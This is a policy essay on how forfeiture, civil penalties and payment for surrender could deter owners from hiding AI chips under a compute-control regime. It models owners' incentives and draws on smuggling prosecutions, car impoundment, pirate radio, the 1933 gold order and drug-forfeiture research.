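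The shell company has no privilege against self-incrimination, but the person who signs its declaration may fear being prosecuted personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the head of a small company must hand over its records even if they incriminate him. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell the jury that he produced them. A chip statute could apply the same rule to company declarations by barring the signature as evidence in any trial of the person who signed.

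### Who decides on a civil penalty

Agencies prefer to impose fines themselves because it is quicker than going to court. ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose fines after its own hearing, without a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, may not always allow this.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a hedge fund manager and his firm were entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought to fine them for fraud. The commission had fined them $300,000 after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court reasoned that the fine was meant to punish and deter, which is traditionally a matter for courts of law, and that the commission's claim closely resembled a common-law action for fraud.

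The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury. It distinguished the case on the ground that those rules were unknown to the common law. A duty to enter processors in a federal register is also unknown to the common law, so *Atlas Roofing* may allow an agency to penalize simple lateness without a jury. A penalty for a false declaration looks more like a penalty for common-law fraud. The government could also defend ECRA's fines on the ground that Congress has long controlled foreign commerce through executive officials, but this would not help much with chips that stay in the United States.

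The Federal Communications Commission fined the large mobile carriers for failing to protect their customers' location data, which raised the question of whether it is constitutional for an agency to impose a fine first and leave the jury trial for later. A carrier that refuses to pay can wait for the government to sue and then have a jury trial. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T because the commission had already found the company liable. The Second Circuit upheld a fine of nearly $47 million against Verizon, which had given up its chance of a trial by paying and appealing. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases.

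Congress could avoid this question in a chip statute by letting the agency propose a penalty and giving the owner 30 days to accept it. If the owner refused, the government would have to sue in a federal district court, where either side could demand a jury and the agency's findings would carry no weight. The owner would not have to pay anything before judgment, and the agency could not deny a license merely because the owner had asked for a trial.

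This would slow the second step but not the third. Officers could seize undeclared chips while the owner contested the penalty, and a claimant can normally get a jury trial in a forfeiture case over property seized on land, as the Langbords did for their gold coins. Most late filers would probably accept a $20,000 penalty rather than pay lawyers to contest it. The government would mainly have to go to court over large penalties and disputed facts, such as whether four companies with 16 chips each are really one owner.

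## When the threat of losing the chips deters concealment

Whatever penalties Congress chooses, owners will weigh them against what the hidden chips are worth. Most economic work on such decisions builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He wrote the expected utility of an offense in roughly this form:

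EU = p·u(Y − f) + (1 − p)·u(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and u is the utility the person gets from a given sum.

Only the product of p and f matters to someone indifferent to risk. A 10 percent chance of losing $1 million deters that person as much as a 50 percent chance of losing $200,000. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy against such people would be to convict very few of them and fine those few enormous sums. In Becker's framework, the common belief among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity is true only of offenders who like risk.

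### Owners who cannot pay

A large fine is no use against somebody who has no money. Shavell (1986) studied this problem for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have. Such people therefore take too many risks and too little care.

Wrongdoers who are too poor to pay pose a different problem from those who are too hard to catch, but legal economists have often used the same terms for both. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing them. The shell company with 64 H100s presents both problems. No fine can cost it much more than its $2 million of chips, and the people behind it may be abroad. Forfeiture works even if nobody finds those people, but it cannot collect more than the chips are worth.

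To go beyond that limit, the government has to reach other people or other assets. Shavell's suggestions include making parent companies or shareholders liable, requiring a minimum level of assets, and using prison. A minimum-asset rule for chips could be a deposit that buyers get back once they register their chips. It would work only for chips sold after the law passed, and it would burden small, honest buyers. Prison is expensive for society, and *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) concludes that a government should use fines as far as it can before adding prison. By the same reasoning, a government should first threaten to take the chips, and add prison only if that threat is too weak.

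### A model of the 64-chip decision

Suppose the people behind the shell company can either surrender the chips or hide them. Five quantities determine which pays better:

- **U** is what the chips are worth to them if they stay hidden.
- **C** is what they receive for surrendering the chips.
- **p** is the chance that officials find the chips.
- **q** is the chance that, once officials have found the chips, the people behind the company are punished personally.
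- **L** is the cost of that punishment to them, in money.

If the government forfeits any chips it finds and also prosecutes, hiding pays when

(1 − p)U − pqL > C

The first term is the value of the chips multiplied by the chance of keeping them, and the second is the expected punishment. Solving for p gives the chance of discovery above which a risk-neutral owner would surrender the chips: (U − C) / (U + qL).

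The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Let U be $2.5 million, a little above the market price, because computing capacity outside government supervision would probably become scarce. Let q be 0.5 and L be $4 million, about the largest civil fine ECRA's formula would allow for these chips.

If the government pays $2 million for surrendered chips, the owners gain only $500,000 by hiding them successfully. Forfeiture alone then deters them once p exceeds 20 percent. Adding the personal penalty lowers the threshold to about 11 percent.

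If the government pays nothing for surrendered chips, forfeiture alone never deters owners from hiding them. Owners who are caught hiding chips lose no more than those who surrender them, so any chance of escaping discovery makes hiding the better choice. With the personal penalty added, surrender becomes the better choice only when p, the chance of discovery, exceeds 56 percent.

Now suppose the government can prosecute people but cannot forfeit the chips without a conviction. If the owners keep the chips unless they are punished, hiding pays when

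(1 − pq)U − pqL > C

The thresholds are about 15 percent with full payment and 77 percent with none. The table adds a case in which the owners are mostly out of reach, so q is only 0.1. It also includes a surrender order, under which officials take any chips they find but still pay for them.

| What happens when officials find the chips | C = $2 million, q = 0.5 | C = 0, q = 0.5 | C = $2 million, q = 0.1 | C = 0, q = 0.1 |
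|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture only | 20% | Never deters | 20% | Never deters |
| Forfeiture and personal penalty | 11% | 56% | 17% | 86% |
| Personal penalty only, and unpunished owners keep the chips | 15% | 77% | 77% | Never deters |
| Surrender order and personal penalty | 20% | 56% | 56% | 86% |

When owners are paid for surrendering their chips and q is 0.5, prosecution alone deters concealment at a lower chance of discovery than forfeiture alone does. The ranking reverses when q falls below U / (U + L), which is about 0.38 here. Forfeiture therefore has its clearest advantage against owners whom prosecutors rarely reach, as long as those owners would have received something for surrendering.

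In this model, detection matters more than severity, even for owners who are indifferent to risk. At a 10 percent chance of discovery (p), the expected loss from forfeiture and punishment together is $450,000. Doubling p adds another $450,000 because it makes both losses more likely, while doubling L or q adds only $200,000.

### What forfeiture adds to a surrender order

Prosecution looks weak in the table partly because of the assumption that unpunished owners keep their chips. That assumption is doubtful, because a law requiring owners to surrender chips would presumably let officials collect any they found, even without a conviction.

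With such an order, hiding pays when

(1 − p)U + pC − pqL > C

This formula differs from the forfeiture formula only in the term pC. Without forfeiture, owners who fail to hide their chips still receive the payment they would have received for surrendering on time. In this model, forfeiture only takes away that payment, so it has no effect if there is no payment. With a payment of $2 million and q at 0.5, forfeiture lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 11 percent.

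A surrender order backed by neither forfeiture nor penalties works less well than one backed by either. Owners who hide their chips either keep them or, if caught, receive the same payment as everyone else, so they have no financial reason to come forward.

Congress could try to get the same result by refusing to pay anyone who missed the deadline, but a late owner might then sue under the Takings Clause. Forfeiture may deter concealment largely because it gives the government a lawful reason not to pay.

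The payment doesn't have to be cash. The draft treaty allows owners to use their chips remotely in a monitored facility. For a company that rents out ordinary computing time, this could be worth nearly as much as keeping the chips at home. C would be much lower for someone who wanted to run a prohibited training project.

The government could also raise C instead of looking harder for chips. If it paid $2.4 million for the cluster, forfeiture alone would deter concealment at a 4 percent chance of discovery. The extra $400,000 would be a transfer to the owner, but taxpayers would have to fund it for every owner, including those who would have surrendered for less.

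### How likely discovery is

How useful these thresholds are depends on what p might realistically be. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that as the permitted amount of computing shrinks, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden capacity. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 64-chip cluster draws about 80 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

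Records of who bought the chips are more promising. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. The agency would probably write to a company that bought 64 H100s in its own name, but it might never contact one that bought them through four front companies and a foreign broker.

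*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could help reveal a hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources such as whistleblowers, leaks and interviews as highly feasible.

Even a small cluster needs people to install, power and use it, and any of them could report it. If each person who knows about the chips independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting them, four people would raise p just above the 11 percent threshold and eight would raise it above 20 percent. Reaching 56 percent would take 27. The independence assumption overstates the risk, since owners can choose loyal staff and tell most of them nothing. Still, a business with customers and technicians could plausibly face a risk of 11 or 20 percent. A careful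 owner with a few trusted people seems unlikely to face a risk above 50 percent, which makes payment for surrender more important than any of the penalties.

### Costs that move the threshold

The model leaves out several factors that can change the result considerably. In the table below, the government pays $2 million for surrender, and each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Forfeiture only | Forfeiture and personal penalty |
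|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 11% |
| Hiding costs $300,000 | 8% | 4% |
| The government also takes $500,000 of other equipment | 17% | 10% |
| Officials find the chips after the owners have had half their value | 40% | 15% |
| The company owes $1.2 million that nobody has guaranteed | 38% | 15% |
| The chips are worth $10 million to the owners | 80% | 67% |

Concealment can be expensive, because the owners may have to rent separate rooms, pay more for power and turn away customers who ask questions. If this costs them $500,000, they have nothing to gain from hiding the chips, even if nobody is looking for them. But spending on concealment can also reduce p, the chance of discovery. With forfeiture and the personal penalty, each percentage point reduction is worth $45,000 to the owners, and more if penalties are heavier.

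Taking other equipment penalizes hiding chips only if an owner who complied would have kept that equipment. Forfeiture can then deter hiding without any payment for surrender, though in this example only when p exceeds 83 percent. Taking a building worth $20 million would have a much larger effect, but the building would usually belong to someone other than the chips' owner.

The basic formula treats discovery as if it happened on the first day, but the owners may use the chips or rent them out for years before officers arrive. Adding the owners' profits to the penalty would correct for this, if the government could collect that money.

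The loan illustrates Shavell's point about assets, since the owners can lose only the money they put in. A personal guarantee would restore the original threshold, provided the guarantor could pay.

The cost of prison is harder to put in dollars. Becker counted a prisoner's lost earnings and the value they place on their freedom, so the same sentence costs a well-paid executive more than someone with poor prospects. For an executive, $4 million may be too low for L. But a shell company could pay a nominee to serve as director and take the blame. The threat of prison would then add little to the owners' costs beyond the nominee's fee.

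Owners can also change their minds after the deadline. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) found in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that reporting schemes save enforcement resources, but these schemes depend on reporting being cheaper than waiting. Suppose the shell company hides its chips for 90 days and could declare them for a reduced penalty of $90,000 and still receive the $2 million. With the other figures unchanged, it would come forward if it thought the remaining chance of discovery was above 13 percent. After a year, with $730,000 owing and no discount, that threshold would be 27 percent. A daily penalty encourages owners to declare on time, but it also gives those who miss the deadline a stronger reason to stay hidden with each day that passes.

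### When the chips belong to somebody else

Johnson and Miceli (2013), in *Asset Forfeiture Laws and Criminal Deterrence*, add forfeiture to Becker's model differently, by having the offender rent the asset from an owner who cannot tell honest customers from criminals. If the government takes assets used in crimes, owners raise the rent for everyone to cover the risk, and the higher rent deters some offenders.

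Forfeiture also puts off some honest customers. Johnson and Miceli show that it is therefore never worthwhile if the government can set a fine as high as it likes. Forfeiture may be worthwhile if offenders cannot pay such a fine, and the case for it strengthens as the harm grows and the chance of catching offenders falls. Hidden AI chips meet these conditions fairly well.

But higher rent can be a very weak deterrent to hiding leased chips. Suppose 1 percent of the companies leasing 64 H100s hide them, and officials find and seize a fifth of those clusters each year. To cover its expected losses, a lessor would have to add only about $4,000 a year to the rent on each $2 million cluster. That would hardly deter somebody who expected to gain $500,000 from hiding the chips.

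A lessor that can identify suspicious customers could be better off refusing to deal with them. The register check in paragraph 7 of the model clause would give lessors both a way and a reason to do so. CAFRA's ordinary defense protects a lessor that did not know about the violation, so it removes both the burden on honest customers and this indirect deterrent.

Johnson and Miceli leave out the case in which the government finds the asset but not the offender, which is the main reason for using forfeiture against hidden chips. Including it would strengthen the argument for forfeiture when the offender owns the hardware, because the offender could lose the chips without being arrested. Their warning about incentives would still apply. The published version, *Asset Forfeiture as a Law Enforcement Tool* (Miceli and Johnson, 2016), concludes that taking an asset's full value is not generally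 the best policy for society, and that agencies mainly interested in revenue are likely to overuse forfeiture.

### Owners whom the threat will not move

Some owners value their chips far above the market price. A group that expects a secret training project to make it rich or powerful may not care what H100s cost. If the cluster is worth $10 million to such a group, a payment of $2 million and the original penalties deter it only when p exceeds 67 percent. L would have to be about $125 million to deter it when p is 11 percent, and almost nobody could pay that much.

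A foreign government can protect the owners even more effectively by replacing the chips they lose, paying their fines and sheltering them from arrest. The owners then lose little from forfeiture and may never suffer a personal penalty. Only pressure on that government would be likely to change their decision to hide the chips.

The owners who respond to payment and forfeiture are therefore mostly those with ordinary commercial uses for their chips. Their compliance still helps investigators, who don't have to look for registered clusters and can spend more time on the rest. But the clusters that stay hidden are more likely to belong to people with dangerous plans.

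### Taking chips out of use

Seizing chips can do some good even if the threat of seizure deterred nobody, because the owner can no longer use them. Criminologists use the term "incapacitation" for the equivalent effect of prison. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) compares incapacitation with deterrence in a model where people live for two periods and decide in each whether to commit a crime.

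In his model, punishment deters only above a certain probability, but incapacitation can bring benefits at any probability above zero. In one of his examples, a 20 percent chance of punishment would deter the young and a 50 percent chance would deter everyone. The best policy is still to catch only 10 percent of offenders and imprison the young among those caught for both periods, because catching more would cost too much.

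The same can be true of chips. If 1,000 owners each hid 64 H100s and officials found 5 percent of the clusters, none of the penalties in the original example would deter them, but the government would still take 3,200 chips out of use. Shavell's condition for incapacitation is that the crimes it prevents would do more harm than the imprisonment costs. This condition is easier to meet with hardware because unplugged servers cost little to store.

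The benefit is smaller because the 64 chips need only about six months to complete a prohibited training run. If officials have an 11 percent chance of finding the chips over four years, spread evenly, their chance of finding them in the first six months is only about 1.5 percent. That level of detection might persuade an ordinary business to surrender its chips for payment, but it would almost never stop a determined group before it finished the run. The group could also copy the trained model elsewhere before officers arrived.

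Another problem is that an owner who loses 64 H100s may buy another 64. Shavell cites the economist Isaac Ehrlich's similar argument that new car thieves may take the place of those in prison, as long as people still want stolen cars. With AI chips, the government has an advantage because few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. If new chips went straight from the factory into monitored facilities, owners could replace their losses only from the remaining hidden stock, which each seizure would shrink.

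## Evidence from comparable enforcement

Nobody appears to have studied whether forfeiture makes owners declare AI chips, which is unsurprising because no duty to surrender them exists. Export cases involve the same hardware but a different violation. Programs that took cars, radio transmitters, gold and cash involved less similar property, but researchers have measured the effects of some of them more carefully.

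### Smuggled chips

Operation Gatekeeper is the best-documented case. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. That is roughly 31 percent of the chips' value, but both totals are minimums and the seizures included cash.

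Hsu agreed to buy just over 7,000 chips from Lenovo through his shell company, Hao Global. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 of them as having reached China, based on his plea deal. By that count, about three quarters never got there, because agents stopped them or he never shipped them.

The Wire China describes how the scheme changed. The first order, 60 circuit boards that each held up to eight processors, traveled from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong without trouble. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents detained the next shipment, of 32 boards, in Atlanta. Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with an invented brand name, SANDKYAN, and the paperwork listed the chips as adapters. In May, after a tip, agents quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers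 thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account.

In the Atlanta detention, officials took hardware but left the people alone. The smugglers lost up to 256 processors and a route, but carried on. They seem to have treated the loss as a business expense, though one case is not enough to tell how other smugglers would react.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. He faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that he had agreed to cooperate in the hope of a lighter sentence, but it is unclear what sentence he received. Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty and were due to stand trial in June 2026.

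By then the government had decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to some Chinese customers. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that the judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over White House records about that decision and had postponed the trial. He soon dropped the demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), and there appears to have been no verdict since. In a forfeiture suit over the same chips, the government would still have to show that exporting them in 2025 was unlawful, but not that either man broke the law willfully.

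In the Tampa case, the front company that called itself a real estate firm allegedly arranged four exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) states that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China in the first two. Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s through the indictment, so they need a conviction unless they also file a civil forfeiture case against the chips. The outcome of the Tampa case is also unclear.

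The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accuse the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, the manager Steven Chang and the broker Willy Sun of using false documents and dummy servers to hide sales to China. The servers were worth about $2.5 billion, and according to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places $510 million worth in China.

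EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say inspectors saw nonworking dummies after the real machines had gone to China. A recording from that December allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. Inspectors who compared stickers with a chip register might have found nothing wrong, so they would need to check the electronic identifiers as well.

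Sun's guilty plea became public in October 2026, when Tom's Hardware covered it in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Taiwanese prosecutors have separately charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

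US authorities arrested Greg Lui in October 2026 over more than $300 million worth of servers. He allegedly shipped them in 2023 and 2024 through a company called Earthmade Computer, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026), so the arrest came around two years after the last shipments. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official said the customer was the Chinese government, which is unlikely to return the servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case, from March 2026, in which three people allegedly signed false certificates for 750 servers.

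| Case | Hardware sent or sought | Stopped or seized | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Over $50 million in chips and cash | Two guilty pleas, and a trial postponed in June 2026 |
| Front company, Tampa | 400 A100s sent, plus two failed exports | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | Charged, outcome unclear |
| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | Unclear | One guilty plea, one defendant contesting the charges, one at large |
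| Lui, Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers | Unclear | Charged in October 2026 |
| False certificates, March 2026 | 750 servers worth about $170 million | Unclear | Three arrests |

In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed one loophole by announcing that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials who stop an unlicensed shipment bound for Malaysia would no longer need evidence that it was going on to China. But the exception for US-headquartered buyers could make an American shell company more valuable to smugglers.

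### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, then discounts for false allegations and adds chips whose diversion nobody noticed. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one probably handles, which gives a median of about 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses, especially about how much smuggling stays hidden.

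Other researchers have reached lower but overlapping figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). The underlying CNAS (2025) report found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warns that sellers' figures are unreliable.

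Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of government records.

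Even if agents stopped all of the roughly 5,200 Gatekeeper chips that did not reach China, as well as the 50 H200s in Tampa, they would have intercepted less than 1 percent of the chips smugglers sent, using Epoch AI's median estimate, or just under 2 percent using its lowest. Officials may have detained other chips without announcing it, so the true rate could be several times higher. It would still be well below 11 percent, the lowest threshold in the original 64-chip example.

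Smugglers also earn enough to absorb losses. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler selling at those prices could lose between a third and a half of all shipments and still break even.

Authorities are much better at detecting smuggling after it has happened. Epoch AI assumes a median probability of 25 percent that investigators or journalists eventually detect a diverted chip, a figure based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Late detection helps prosecutors, who may still find the seller in California, but it doesn't help authorities seize chips that are already in Shenzhen.

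Undeclared chips in an American data center are different, because a year-old sales record can still lead officers to the machines.

### Impounded cars

Research on car impoundment comes closest to testing what happens when officials take the object as well as punish the person. From 1995, California police could impound a car for 30 days if its driver had a suspended or revoked license, or no license. David DeYoung, a researcher at the state's motor vehicle department, evaluated the law in *An Evaluation of the Specific Deterrent Effects of Vehicle Impoundment on Suspended, Revoked, and Unlicensed Drivers in California* (1999). He compared drivers who lost their cars in 1995 with similar drivers from 1994, who would have lost theirs had the law been in force, and adjusted for differences in their records.

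In the year after police impounded their cars, first offenders had about 24 percent fewer convictions for driving without a valid license and about 25 percent fewer crashes than the comparison group. Repeat offenders had about 34 percent fewer convictions and about 38 percent fewer crashes.

Ohio courts could immobilize or impound the cars of repeat drunk drivers and people who drove with suspended licenses. Robert Voas, Scott Tippetts and Eileen Taylor found a similar pattern in the counties around Columbus and Cincinnati, which they studied in *Temporary Vehicle Immobilization* (1997) and *Temporary Vehicle Impoundment in Ohio* (1998). Offenders committed fewer new offenses while they were without their cars, and a smaller reduction remained after the cars became available again.

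None of these studies used random assignment. The Ohio offenders who kept their cars may have differed from those who lost them, and anything else that changed in California between 1994 and 1995 could have affected DeYoung's results. Some owners never collected their cars, so the effect may have lasted partly because they had nothing to drive. The comparison drivers still faced fines, suspensions or jail, so the studies measure what taking the car adds to punishing the driver. They cannot show that taking the car would work better alone.

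DeYoung's follow-up, *An Evaluation of the General Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment on Suspended and Revoked Drivers in California* (2000), is less encouraging for a surrender program. DeYoung examined whether the law also changed the behavior of suspended drivers who had not lost a car. Their crashes fell after the law took effect, but so did other drivers' crashes, and he found no convincing evidence that the threat of impoundment was responsible. A surrender duty relies mainly on this kind of deterrence because it has to persuade owners whom officers have never visited.

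The threat may have failed because few suspended drivers knew about the law or expected to be stopped. Owners of 64 H100s would probably hear about a surrender duty from their lawyers or suppliers, but it is less clear that they would expect officers to find them.

California also allowed forfeiture of cars owned by repeat offenders, a power that Peck and Voas (2002) examined in *Forfeiture Programs in California: Why So Few?* Most communities did not use it. Impoundment takes a car off the road at once, while forfeiture requires a prosecutor to prepare a case over property that may be worth very little. Chips worth $2 million would justify that legal work much more easily.

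### Unlicensed radio

Pirate radio is an example of forfeiture applied to cheap equipment. Anyone who broadcasts without a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can receive a warning, then a fine. Under 47 U.S.C. 510, the government may also seize and forfeit the transmitter and other equipment used or possessed with "willful and knowing intent" to break the licensing rules. Prosecutors ask a court for a warrant against the equipment, and federal marshals carry it out.

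Investigators can find an unlicensed radio station fairly easily by tracing its signal to the antenna. Keeping it off the air is harder because a small FM transmitter may cost a few thousand dollars or less, and the operator can set up another on a different roof.

Congress responded with the PIRATE Act of 2020, which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before inflation adjustments. It also required the FCC to conduct annual sweeps of the five cities with the most pirate stations. The FCC began warning landlords that they could be fined for knowingly allowing pirate broadcasts from their buildings.

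In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission fined two brothers in Queens, New York, about $2.3 million for running a station called Radio Impacto 2. They had kept broadcasting despite several warnings, an earlier fine and a seizure of their equipment by marshals. Neither the earlier fine nor the seizure stopped them, so the case does not show that fines work better than forfeiture. It suggests that seizing a transmitter does little to deter someone who can buy another within days.

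Large fines are also difficult to collect. In 2019 the FCC proposed to fine a Boston-area operator, Gerlens Cesar, $453,015. It reportedly settled the following year for $5,000, about 1 percent of that amount, with a much larger sum due if he broadcast again. The FCC does not seem to publish what share of these fines it collects or how often operators reoffend, and nobody appears to have compared operators who lost equipment with similar operators who were only fined. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the most persistent offenders attract the most attention.

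Like many pirate radio operators, the shell company has few assets, but its H100s would be far harder to replace than a transmitter. The landlord warnings apply better to chips, because a data center firm has more to lose than its customer does and can disconnect the machines the same day.

### The gold order of 1933

The federal government has already required Americans to hand over a valuable and easily hidden asset. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to banks by May 1. Each person could keep $100 in coins, and the order exempted rare coins and gold used in industry or art. The government paid the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Someone who willfully kept more could face a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

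Nobody knows exactly how many people obeyed, because nobody knew how much gold coin the public held. In January 1934 officials removed about $287 million in unreturned coins from the figures for money in circulation, assuming they had been lost, melted or taken abroad. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz (1963) suspected in *A Monetary History of the United States* that people had illegally kept most of them. If they were right, the threat of a heavy prison sentence and the offer of full payment did not persuade many holders to surrender their coins.

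At the end of January 1934, the government raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce, so anyone who had kept coins and could sell them abroad stood to receive 69 percent more than someone who had surrendered theirs. Restricting private AI chips could similarly raise the value of those still in private hands. If the government fixed the payment for surrendered chips at the start, hiding them might become more attractive each month.

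Records helped the government recover gold. In March 1933, a month before the order, the Federal Reserve said it would list people who had recently withdrawn gold and not brought it back. Crowds of depositors then returned their coins to the banks. Patriotism and relief that the banking panic was ending probably contributed, but the depositors also knew that a bank clerk could name them. Distributors' sales records could put similar pressure on companies that bought H100s in their own names.

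The best-known prosecution was of Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer with 27 gold bars in a vault at Chase National Bank. He asked for them in September 1933, the bank refused, and he sued. A grand jury indicted him almost immediately. The usual account is that the prosecution failed but the government got the gold anyway.

That account is broadly right but incomplete. Campbell faced two charges under a replacement order that Roosevelt had issued in August. Judge John Woolsey rejected the charge of unlawfully holding gold because the President had signed the order, while Congress had given the power to demand delivery of gold to the Secretary of the Treasury. Woolsey appears to have let the charge of failing to report the gold proceed. Campbell lost his suit against the bank. The Treasury Secretary then issued a valid order, and later accounts agree that the government took the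 bars.

Campbell kept his gold openly at a large bank that preferred to obey the government, so officials never had to look for it. The 64 H100s in a commercial data center are in much the same position once the operator learns they are undeclared. Coins in a kitchen drawer were far safer from seizure, and so would be a few servers in a private warehouse.

Congress added forfeiture in section 4 of the Gold Reserve Act of 1934. Gold that people withheld or held in violation of the act became subject to forfeiture under customs procedures, with an added penalty equal to twice the gold's value. The section did not require proof that the owner knew the law. It is probably the closest American precedent for forfeiting chips that an owner refuses to surrender.

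In *United States v. One Solid Gold Object in Form of a Rooster* (1962), the government used the power against a statue that a Nevada casino had commissioned to advertise its restaurant. The casino kept the statue because a jury decided it was a genuine work of art. A chip statute with a broad exception for research would produce similar arguments about whether a cluster was really for research.

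### Drug money and police budgets

Most forfeiture statistics come from drug cases, and the studies disagree. In *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue?* (2019), the economist Brian Kelly compared local police forces' income from the main federal forfeiture-sharing program with crime and drug use in their areas. Forces that received more money did not solve more crimes, and drug use did not fall. But when local unemployment rose by one percentage point, seizures for forfeiture rose by about 9 percent, which suggests that agencies seize more when budgets are tight. Kelly's *Does Forfeiture Work?* (2021) examined five states that use forfeiture heavily and again found no clear benefit for fighting crime.

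The Institute for Justice, which published both studies, is a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture and represented the owner of the Land Rover in *Timbs*. That is a reason to check its methods, but other economists have also found that financial incentives affect policing. In *Finders Keepers* (2007), Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson showed that local governments cut police budgets when seizures increase, and that police respond to what they can keep after those cuts.

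Other evidence suggests that forfeiture does affect crime. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (2017), by Shawn Kantor, Carl Kitchens and Steven Pawlowski, examines the 1984 federal law that first let local police share forfeiture proceeds. It compares places where the federal terms were more generous than state law with places where the federal law made little difference. Crime fell by about 17 percent where police could keep more. Police also focused more on drugs, and road deaths increased, apparently because officers spent less time on traffic.

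Forfeiture's defenders can cite the first result, but it does not show that criminals feared losing property. The money may have paid for more policing, or the prospect of receiving it may have made officers work harder. Kelly's findings are no clearer, because shared forfeiture income is a small part of most police budgets, and even a useful program might not measurably change local crime figures.

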